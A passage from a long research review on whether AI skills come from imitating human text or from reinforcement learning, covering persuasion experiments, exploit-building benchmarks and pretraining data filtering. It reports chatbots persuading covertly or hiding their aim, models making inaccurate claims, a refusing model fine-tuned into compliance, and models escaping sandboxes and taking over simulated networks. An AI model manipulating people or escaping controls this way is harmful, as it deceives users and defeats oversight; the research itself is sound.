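When GPT-3 came out in 2020, people had written nearly all the text online. Developers of recent base models deliberately add text that people didn't write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a midtraining phase, typically of 100 to 500 billion tokens, meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by showing it habits such as checking its work and backtracking. According to the guide, the same reinforcement learning method greatly improved Qwen models, which had been through such a phase, but failed on Llama models, which had not.

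Some of this material records AI systems at work. *MidTool* (2026) trains Qwen base models on synthetic examples of tool use before any post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another base model, trained on records of tool use converted from ordinary multistep text, more records generated in artificial environments, and attempts that the developers' own models had made during reinforcement learning.

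A model trained on those attempts still learns to predict the next token, but another model wrote the text, and that model got part of its skill from rewards. If the new base model then performs well as an agent, some of its skill came indirectly from the other model's trial and error.

Qin and colleagues measured how much such text can matter by running their bug-repair test at several points while pretraining their own model. Before the model had seen any records of agents at work, it fixed 10% of the bugs on a single attempt. By the end of the next stage, which introduced those records, it fixed 27%. It could already issue valid commands before that stage, but afterwards it edited files and tested its changes far more often. The stage also increased the length of text the model trained on at once from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, which probably helped with long tasks too.

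The 10% is closer to what human text alone provides, but it isn't an exact measure because the preceding stage included questions with answers and examples of following instructions. Human text may not account for the whole 38% that the best base model achieved, since that model's training text may have included similar records.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that midtraining should supply the basic skills a model lacks, which reinforcement learning can then combine and strengthen. If developers follow this advice, it will be harder to distinguish the imitation argument from the raw-material view by comparing a model before and after post-training, because the midtraining text will already contain the results of practice.

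The results from 2026 are therefore good evidence for the imitation argument's claim that a model can acquire working skills by predicting text, but weaker evidence for its claim that the skills came from people. GPT-3 provides clearer evidence for the second claim, but it was a much less capable model, and Goldstein and colleagues tested only one of the three skills. A developer could learn more about where the skills come from by giving security tasks to the same model just before and just after AI-written records enter its training, while keeping the length of the training texts constant.

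## Persuasion: copying successful persuaders compared with rewarding success

Researchers have come closest to changing one part of a model's training at a time in studies of persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They compared models with different amounts of pretraining, models trained to copy successful conversations, and models whose replies a reward model had chosen.

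Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after exchanging messages with a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Across everything the researchers tested, final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a control group that had no such conversation.

### More pretraining with the same post-training

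Companies post-train their models in different and mostly unpublished ways, which makes it hard to tell what pretraining contributes. The researchers therefore gave openly available models the same post-training, using 100,000 examples of ordinary dialogue unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with 1.83 more points of attitude change (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model had about 5,000 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold increases, which corresponds to a difference of about 6.8 points on this trend.

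The imitation argument predicts this result. Both the result and GPT-3's success at writing propaganda before any post-training are hard to reconcile with the view that models become persuasive only when developers train them for it. But larger models have also learned more facts and follow instructions more reliably, and either could make them more persuasive without any more skill in rhetoric. The result is also consistent with the form-only view, which predicts that larger models will write more convincing text.

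Among models that companies post-trained themselves, size had no reliable effect (0.32 points per tenfold increase, interval −1.18 to 1.85). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from 100 times more pretraining. Something OpenAI changed in post-training made the newer version more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally.

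### Copying dialogues and choosing replies

To find out what kind of post-training makes a model more persuasive, the researchers tried two methods on each of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier part of the study. The other used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would move. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also tested the methods together and found no sign that either changed the effect of the other.

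| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Without either method, the two models moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points, so the reward model raised their effect by about a third. It raised the smaller Llama model's effect from roughly 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the older version of GPT-4o.

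Copying failed and feedback about success worked, but this supports the raw-material view less than it might seem to, because the reward model never changed the Llama model. It chose each reply from at least 12 that the Llama model had already written. The Llama model could produce more persuasive replies but had no good way to identify them. In that respect the result resembles the mathematics problems that base models could solve on some attempts but not reliably.

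The reward model added information about outcomes, which persuasive writing seldom records. The raw-material view is therefore right that a persuader benefits from learning what works, but imitation can still explain where the replies came from. It is less certain how much of the writing ability came from pretraining alone, because these models had already been trained on the 100,000 ordinary dialogues.

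A little statistics shows when this method should help. If the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model can't identify the best one perfectly, so the expected gain per reply is:

gain ≈ 1.63 × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the replies, and r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the true effects. If a model's 12 replies are nearly alike, s is small and choosing among them gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method added an average of only 0.63 points to commercial models, which started from 9.8. Heavy post-training may have made those models' replies more uniform.

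The reward model favoured replies with more facts, which raised the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. When the researchers compared different instructions to the models, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is rough, because a claim may not add the same amount of persuasion in both settings, but it is consistent with the reward model also selecting for something besides the amount of information.

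### Why copying added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues took all of the roughly 9,000 copied conversations from their own experiments, in which the persuader was always an AI model and never a person. The imitation argument is about copying skilled people, and the result is weak evidence for how much a model gains from that, because a model has less to learn from other models much like itself than from a champion debater.

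Luck probably weakened the examples too. A conversation can end in a large change of opinion because the arguments were good, or because that participant already had doubts or moved the slider carelessly. Suppose that differences in the quality of the arguments have a standard deviation of 2 points and everything else has a standard deviation of 20. When a conversation scores above average, the share of the excess that reflects better arguments is, on average:

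2² / (2² + 20²) = 4/404 ≈ 1%

The top sixth of conversations would then score about 30 points above average, but only 0.3 of those points would come from better arguments. A model that imitated these conversations perfectly would gain only that 0.3. I have no measured values for the two standard deviations.

The figures 2 and 20 are illustrative, but any similar imbalance would make the "most persuasive" conversations only slightly better than the rest.

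The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but it had several times as many conversations, including failed ones, so it could learn which kinds of reply tend to come before a change of mind. A model fine-tuned only on successes has no failures to compare them with. This fine-tuning did change the Llama models' behaviour, as the rise in accuracy shows, but they mostly learned something other than persuasiveness from the examples.

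### A study in which copying helped

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make text more persuasive, so they first fine-tuned it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, which made it compliant. They then fine-tuned it on arguments that the AI company Anthropic had collected to compare its models with human writers. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed more minds.

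The researchers randomly assigned 835 people in the US to read texts on ten political issues from one of these three models, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source. On the study's rating scale, opinions moved by 0.103 after texts from the conspiracy-trained model and by 0.178 after texts from the model that had also learned from arguments. Dividing the difference by the typical spread within the groups, about 0.25, gives a modest effect size (d) of 0.30. The final training stage, which was closest to rewarding success, added almost nothing (d = 0.03).

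The main problem is that the baseline model was a poor persuader. It had just been trained on conspiracy websites, and part of the gain may come from undoing what it learned from them. The study did not compare the final model with the original Llama model. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, even though it was instructed to persuade and given details about each reader. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 experiments, in which a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, so the set-up may have failed to detect the effect of good arguments.

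Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and their data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. The benefit of the argument training fell from 0.146 among readers who initially agreed least with the statements to 0.019 among those who initially agreed most. Participants read fixed texts rather than conversing, and the researchers did not check whether their changes of opinion lasted. The last stage drew its pairs from the same arguments that the model had just copied, so its failure is weak evidence against rewarding success in general.

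The two studies are compatible if copying helps most when a model starts out much less persuasive than the examples it copies. The Llama models in the 2025 study could already hold a sensible conversation, and their examples came from other models. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had been trained to write like a conspiracy website, and at least some of its examples probably came from people. Neither study trained a base model on a large body of text by persuaders known to be good, which would be the most important test of the imitation argument.

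### Competing with debaters and canvassers

Language models now have considerable skill in persuasion, whatever its source. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

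The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on agreement, relative to a non-political chat, and the AI models' lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
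| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

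The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. So people who studied a more successful persuader also copied some of its habits without becoming much more persuasive.

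### Skill per message and the amount of information

The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI models wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to 92 seconds per reply and cut its messages to an average of 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6, so either side could still have had a small advantage.

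The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters over whole conversations, but it used more messages and words. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and roughly 350 words, while the debaters' averaged 4.7 turns and 280 words. The AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with between four and five for the debaters, judging by the size of the increase after coaching. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have persuaded people more. But the AI was following a strategy of providing information, which suits long messages, and it might have done better with one designed for short messages. The data suggest that the AI's skill per message is close to that of strong human persuaders, but they don't settle which is better.

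At full speed, the AI delivered about 1,900 words and 37 claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7. These findings suggest that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave, but slowing it down changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

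This matters for the three views because a computer's speed comes from neither imitation nor reward. A program that has learned to argue about as well as a good debater will beat that debater if it can write five times as much in each message, in a fraction of the time. Pretraining probably supplies many of the facts in those messages. But all the models in the 2026 experiments had been through extensive post-training, so the results can't show how skilled they were before it.

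The AI also had an advantage in raising money. In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence. Nobody slowed the AI down in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the amount of information explains the gap here too. The sums were small, and the people giving them had just received the money.

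Most of the effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

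### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind can be legitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this standard, an AI that lists accurate facts about a policy is persuading, however many people it wins over, but it is manipulating if it invents the facts or hides its aim.

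The experiments show how training for persuasion can lead to manipulation without anyone intending it. In the 2025 study, the instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight tested. It also lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

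Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pressed for more claims runs short of true ones. Rewarding the model for changing opinions doesn't correct this, because an inaccurate claim that sounds relevant gets the same reward as an accurate one.

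Audiences also cannot be relied on to notice inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. This gives some support to the form-only view. If the number of plausible claims is what persuades people, a model can be highly persuasive while knowing less about the subject than it appears to.

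The evidence on covert influence is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and one group of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

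The covert chatbot could argue only when a user raised the subject, so it may have had few chances to say much. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones of the same length. Having few chances to argue would fit the finding that persuasion depends on how much information people receive. The comparison also suggests that laboratory results exaggerate the danger from chatbots in daily use, since few people choose to spend 15 minutes being argued with. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies occur outside them.

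A chatbot that argues openly may still hide its aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw both instructions first. Part of its usual effect therefore depended on people not knowing its aim, and by Simon's definition that part is closer to manipulation.

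## Exploiting software: by-product of general coding skill or the result of targeted training

In the persuasion experiments, researchers could compare the effects of copying and feedback because they ran the last stage of training themselves. For software exploitation, the best evidence comes from commercial models, whose developers publish detailed scores but little about training. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model only to selected partners for defensive use under Project Glasswing. The published scores do not show whether this skill was a by-product of better general programming or came from practice at attacking software.

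### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that could let someone do what its developers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is an input or small program that uses the mistake to do it. Careful reading of the code may be enough to notice a vulnerability, but exploiting it takes a sequence of steps that works against whatever defences remain.

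Much of exploiting software is ordinary programming, because building an exploit, like fixing a bug, starts with working out what unfamiliar code does. An attacker must then control what happens after the fault without changing the code, whereas a programmer fixing the bug can edit the code and stop when the tests pass. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes this extra work as reasoning about how a program behaves in memory, adapting to what happens as it runs and making progress over a long task. A programmer tracking down a difficult bug needs the same abilities, though seldom to the same degree.

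Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with unusually tight controls. The same abilities that made the model good at writing, testing and reasoning about code also raised security concerns.

Even so, models' skills at finding and exploiting flaws haven't improved at the same rate. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, saw the same gap in other leading models. Those models found a fair number of the bugs that Mythos Preview found and wrote thoughtful descriptions of why they mattered, but didn't combine them into a working attack.

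### Two explanations for the jump

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's explanation in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that the company did not explicitly train the model to exploit software, and that this skill was a "downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model much better at repairing flaws.

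Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 cases. The target was a test version of Firefox without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic added attacks on software to the tasks the model practised during reinforcement learning. This is speculation without inside information from the company. One reason to suspect it is that checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, which makes the task well suited to this kind of training. There is also plenty of open-source software to practise on, and Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on programming and testing their security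 skills.

Mythos Preview's uneven gains are another sign of targeted training. It improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. More pretraining usually brings moderate gains across many subjects rather than a large gain in one.

The unevenness is weaker evidence than it seems, because small improvements compound over a long task. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The second model is 1.5 times as reliable at each step but succeeds almost 60 times as often. A general improvement in programming could therefore look like a sudden leap in exploitation.

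The same multiplication should produce leaps in other long tasks, so defenders of the rival explanation can ask why security stood out. Part of the answer may be that Opus 4.6 could build almost no exploits. A model that already completes most of the tasks in a test can't improve its score 60-fold. Anthropic also judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the model had improved overall by more than the previous trend.

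The two explanations overlap. In the rival account, ordinary programming skill gave the model the occasional early success that reinforcement learning needs before it can strengthen anything. In Anthropic's account, the gains in code and autonomy may have come largely from reinforcement learning on ordinary programming. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the training was general or targeted. Even if Anthropic is right, the model did not necessarily learn to build exploits by predicting human text.

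### Where models get stuck

Most older security tests record only whether a model succeeded or, often, whether it made a program crash. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far each attempt got. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Each turn is one round of reasoning and one action. V8's usual defences are on, including a sandbox that walls off part of the computer's memory.

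Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 steps in five stages. Software checks every step, so a model can't pass just by claiming success. For the first two stages, it checks whether the faulty code ran and whether the flawed and repaired versions of V8 behave differently. For the later stages, it uses random values that change on every run, which stops a model from reusing an answer. Each model tried each flaw three times. For each stage, the table shows the number of flaws on which at least one attempt got that far. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were generally available at the time.

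| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers also ran a version with coaching, in which the test program prompted models to continue if they stopped early and to wrap up near the end. In this version, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines the two versions and reports success on 21 of 41 flaws. These totals imply that the model succeeded on 13 flaws in both versions, on five only without coaching and on three only with it. Some of its successes therefore depended on luck or on the set-up. GPT-5.5 also ran its own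 code on one flaw when it used OpenAI's programming tool.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gained some control on about half of the flaws they triggered, and Mythos Preview did so on 35 of 37. At the next stage, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 21 of those 35 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 2 of 13, and Opus 4.7 on none. A small, equal improvement at every stage would not produce this pattern. The pattern might reflect practice at sandbox escapes, but escaping a sandbox itself takes many steps, so small gains could have multiplied within that stage. A lack of time alone doesn't explain the weaker models' failures, because they got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left.

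The models on general release did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. The relevant code is small and self-contained, and the route to some initial control is short and documented. The models gained no control from flaws in the compiler, which translates programs while they run, because exploiting those flaws requires reasoning about how several stages of translation interact. A model that had learned mainly from published explanations would probably show this pattern, but so would any model that finds simple code easier than complicated code.

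Of Mythos Preview's 18 full successes, six involved WebAssembly flaws, three involved flaws in the compiler and related parts, and nine came from a set of older flaws. Its skill was therefore not confined to the best-documented kind of problem. Each attempt cost about $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7.

### More targets, with the defences off

ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. A model receives an input that triggers the flaw and has one two-hour attempt to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag. An AI judge then reads the record to check that the model used the flaw it was given and not an easier one. The researchers switched off standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful tasks with them on.

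| Model | Successes, defences off | Successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the total, but nobody knows how many of the flaws can be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate 60–70% are exploitable with the defences off, so Mythos Preview probably solved 25–29% of the solvable tasks. It also had an extra file of instructions, which makes its lead over the other models slightly harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel the strongest sign of advanced skill.

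When both models were given six hours instead of two, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Anthropic's explanation predicts this, because a more autonomous model should be able to keep working on a long task. But training on long attacks would have the same effect.

Both leading models often captured the flag through a flaw other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times. Usually they had found a more useful flaw nearby, but in rarer cases they abandoned the original as a dead end and searched for others. They may sometimes have drawn on training data about published flaws in old versions of the software. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat these cases as evidence that models can find and exploit flaws without being told about them.

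Opus 4.7's low score is more direct evidence on whether attack skill can be separated from general programming skill. Anthropic released the model soon after announcing Mythos Preview and said it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's security abilities during training. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on a range of other tests but solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks. If the experiments caused the drop, a developer can lower attack skill while general ability rises, which would count against a strict version of the claim that attack skill is a by-product of general coding skill.

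But Opus 4.7 often gave up after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Training may have made it less persistent or less willing while leaving most of its ability in place.

### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who has broken into one program usually needs many more steps to take over an organisation's network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on both tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

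Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. That improvement looks moderate, but complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. An ordinary gain can therefore look like a new ability if a test counts only complete success.

The simulated network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In these tests, Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the version Anthropic released to partners in April later completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed.

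Some of the early argument about Mythos Preview arose because people confused two versions. The earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks, and the April version was better. When Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Seven months is a large lead, but the low end of its interval is quite close to steady progress.

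The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so many of the flaws may have turned up because there was more money for searches. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

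Later models have extended the lead in building exploits, but no later gain has been as large. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the testing firm Irregular, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, 36.7%. In its system card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal security tests and substantially outperforms Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

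Part of the Mythos models' advantage is consistency. In another test, Anthropic gave three models 50 attempts each to trigger 18 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so on only one. In mathematics, reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. The same may have happened here, though practice at ordinary programming could have been enough.

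### An exploit nobody had written up

A model can do well on tests of known flaws through memory as well as skill. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview occasionally referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to exploit some old Linux flaws. They therefore prefer to test it on flaws nobody has found before, which it can't have read about during training. One example is a mistake in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

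Cheng and colleagues used a similar safeguard with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after every model's training data ended. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took a total of about $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million.

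For one V8 flaw in ExploitBench, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's authors, said that he and the developer of an existing exploit had once privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but had quickly dismissed it as too complex. He wrote that Mythos Preview carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

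Lee is well placed to know what has been published about V8, so this is good evidence that the model did more than copy an exploit from its training text. But it is a single case, and it attracted attention because it was so impressive. Anthropic also trained the model partly on private datasets and text written by other models, so the absence of a public write-up doesn't quite prove that the model had seen nothing similar.

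Carlini and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview relies on well-understood techniques, and that the novelty is in the flaws it finds and the ways it combines them. They point out that most human attackers work the same way. If they are right about the model, it could have learned the techniques from text and still have needed considerable skill to combine them.

Novelty does not show where that skill came from, because both prediction and reinforcement learning can produce new combinations. Karvonen's chess models learned only by predicting human games, yet they still played sensible moves in positions that were not in their training data. Lee's example suggests that the model learned more than the form of an exploit, but it doesn't help to decide between general and targeted training.

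### What extra security text adds

Researchers can isolate the effect of text on a chosen subject by training an existing model further on that text. In this method, called continued pretraining, the model still learns only to predict the next token. If nothing else changes, any gain over the original model must come from the added text.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter base model trained further on security text. The developers tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions. *Primus* (2025) started from a similar Llama model already trained to follow instructions. It trained one version on a selected collection of security writing and another on security pages taken from a much larger set of web text. Both versions had a higher combined score than the original on seven security tests.

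Training on more security text does teach a model more about security, as the imitation argument predicts. But the tests mainly measure knowledge, and the raw-material view also predicts that a model will gain knowledge from text. Neither project tested whether its model became better at building exploits. Models this small would probably score close to zero on ExploitGym with or without the extra training, so any improvement would be hard to see.

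A more informative experiment would use a larger base model that already repairs a good share of real bugs. Researchers could train one copy on security text and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then test both on the same exploitation tasks. If the security copy did much better, reading about attacks would be an important source of the skill. If the two did equally well, general programming would be the more likely source. The prompts would have to begin with competent work, because some code models write worse programs after reading buggy ones.

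### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing the tasks that Mythos Preview practised during reinforcement learning. The model's system card says that the training data came from the internet, public and private datasets, and other models, and that Anthropic then gave the model substantial post-training to make it an assistant whose behaviour fits the values the company has set out for Claude. This description does not specify whether any of the tasks involved security. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the June release, lists the training data and methods of Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

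For now, Anthropic's denial deserves more weight than an inference from test scores, because the company knows how it trained the model. But the wording leaves some room for doubt, since a developer could include security challenges in a broad mix of programming tasks and still believe it had not explicitly trained a model to build exploits.

By April 2026, at least one leading AI company had directly trained a model in a related skill. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released that February, to identify software vulnerabilities. This is not evidence about Anthropic's methods, and finding flaws is the part of exploitation where Mythos Preview's advantage is least clear.

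Testing saved copies of the model from different points in training would provide stronger evidence than either company's description. Anthropic could run ExploitGym on the base model, on a copy further trained only on ordinary programming tasks and, if it used security tasks, on a copy trained on those too. A large rise in score after the security tasks would support the targeted-training explanation. If most of the rise came earlier, Anthropic's explanation would look right. The base model's score would show how much of the skill came from prediction alone, but none of the exploitation tests described here included a base model.

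People outside Anthropic can also test the rival explanation. If practice with the right tasks produced most of the skill, other developers should be able to train existing open models to about the level of Mythos Preview within roughly a year, without pretraining a model as large. The open models would already need to program well, so imitation would still explain part of the skill even if the developers succeeded.

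## Hazardous chemistry: what removing the text shows and what text leaves out

If a model learns a dangerous skill from particular documents, a developer should be able to prevent the skill by removing those documents before pretraining. This method, called data filtering, is both a safeguard and a way to test the imitation argument. Researchers can train two models that differ only in their text and compare them, so they don't have to rely on a company's account of its own training. The method should suit hazardous chemistry well because the facts involved are rare and specialised. But most of the experiments have removed text about biology or medicine, so their results apply to chemistry only by analogy.

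### How to filter a training set

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe their filter in unusual detail. Their target was the kind of dual-use biology that the WMDP questions cover. They proceeded in five steps:

1. They collected 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had marked as close to hazardous topics, and 66,360 papers on general biology.
2. A language model picked out technical terms that occur in the marked papers but seldom in ordinary text. The list came to about 6,000 terms, according to a summary by the research group that led the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*.
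3. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
4. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to be on the target topic. Documents above a chosen threshold came out.
5. The researchers trained one model on the filtered text and another on the original. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that both models saw the same number of tokens.

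The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

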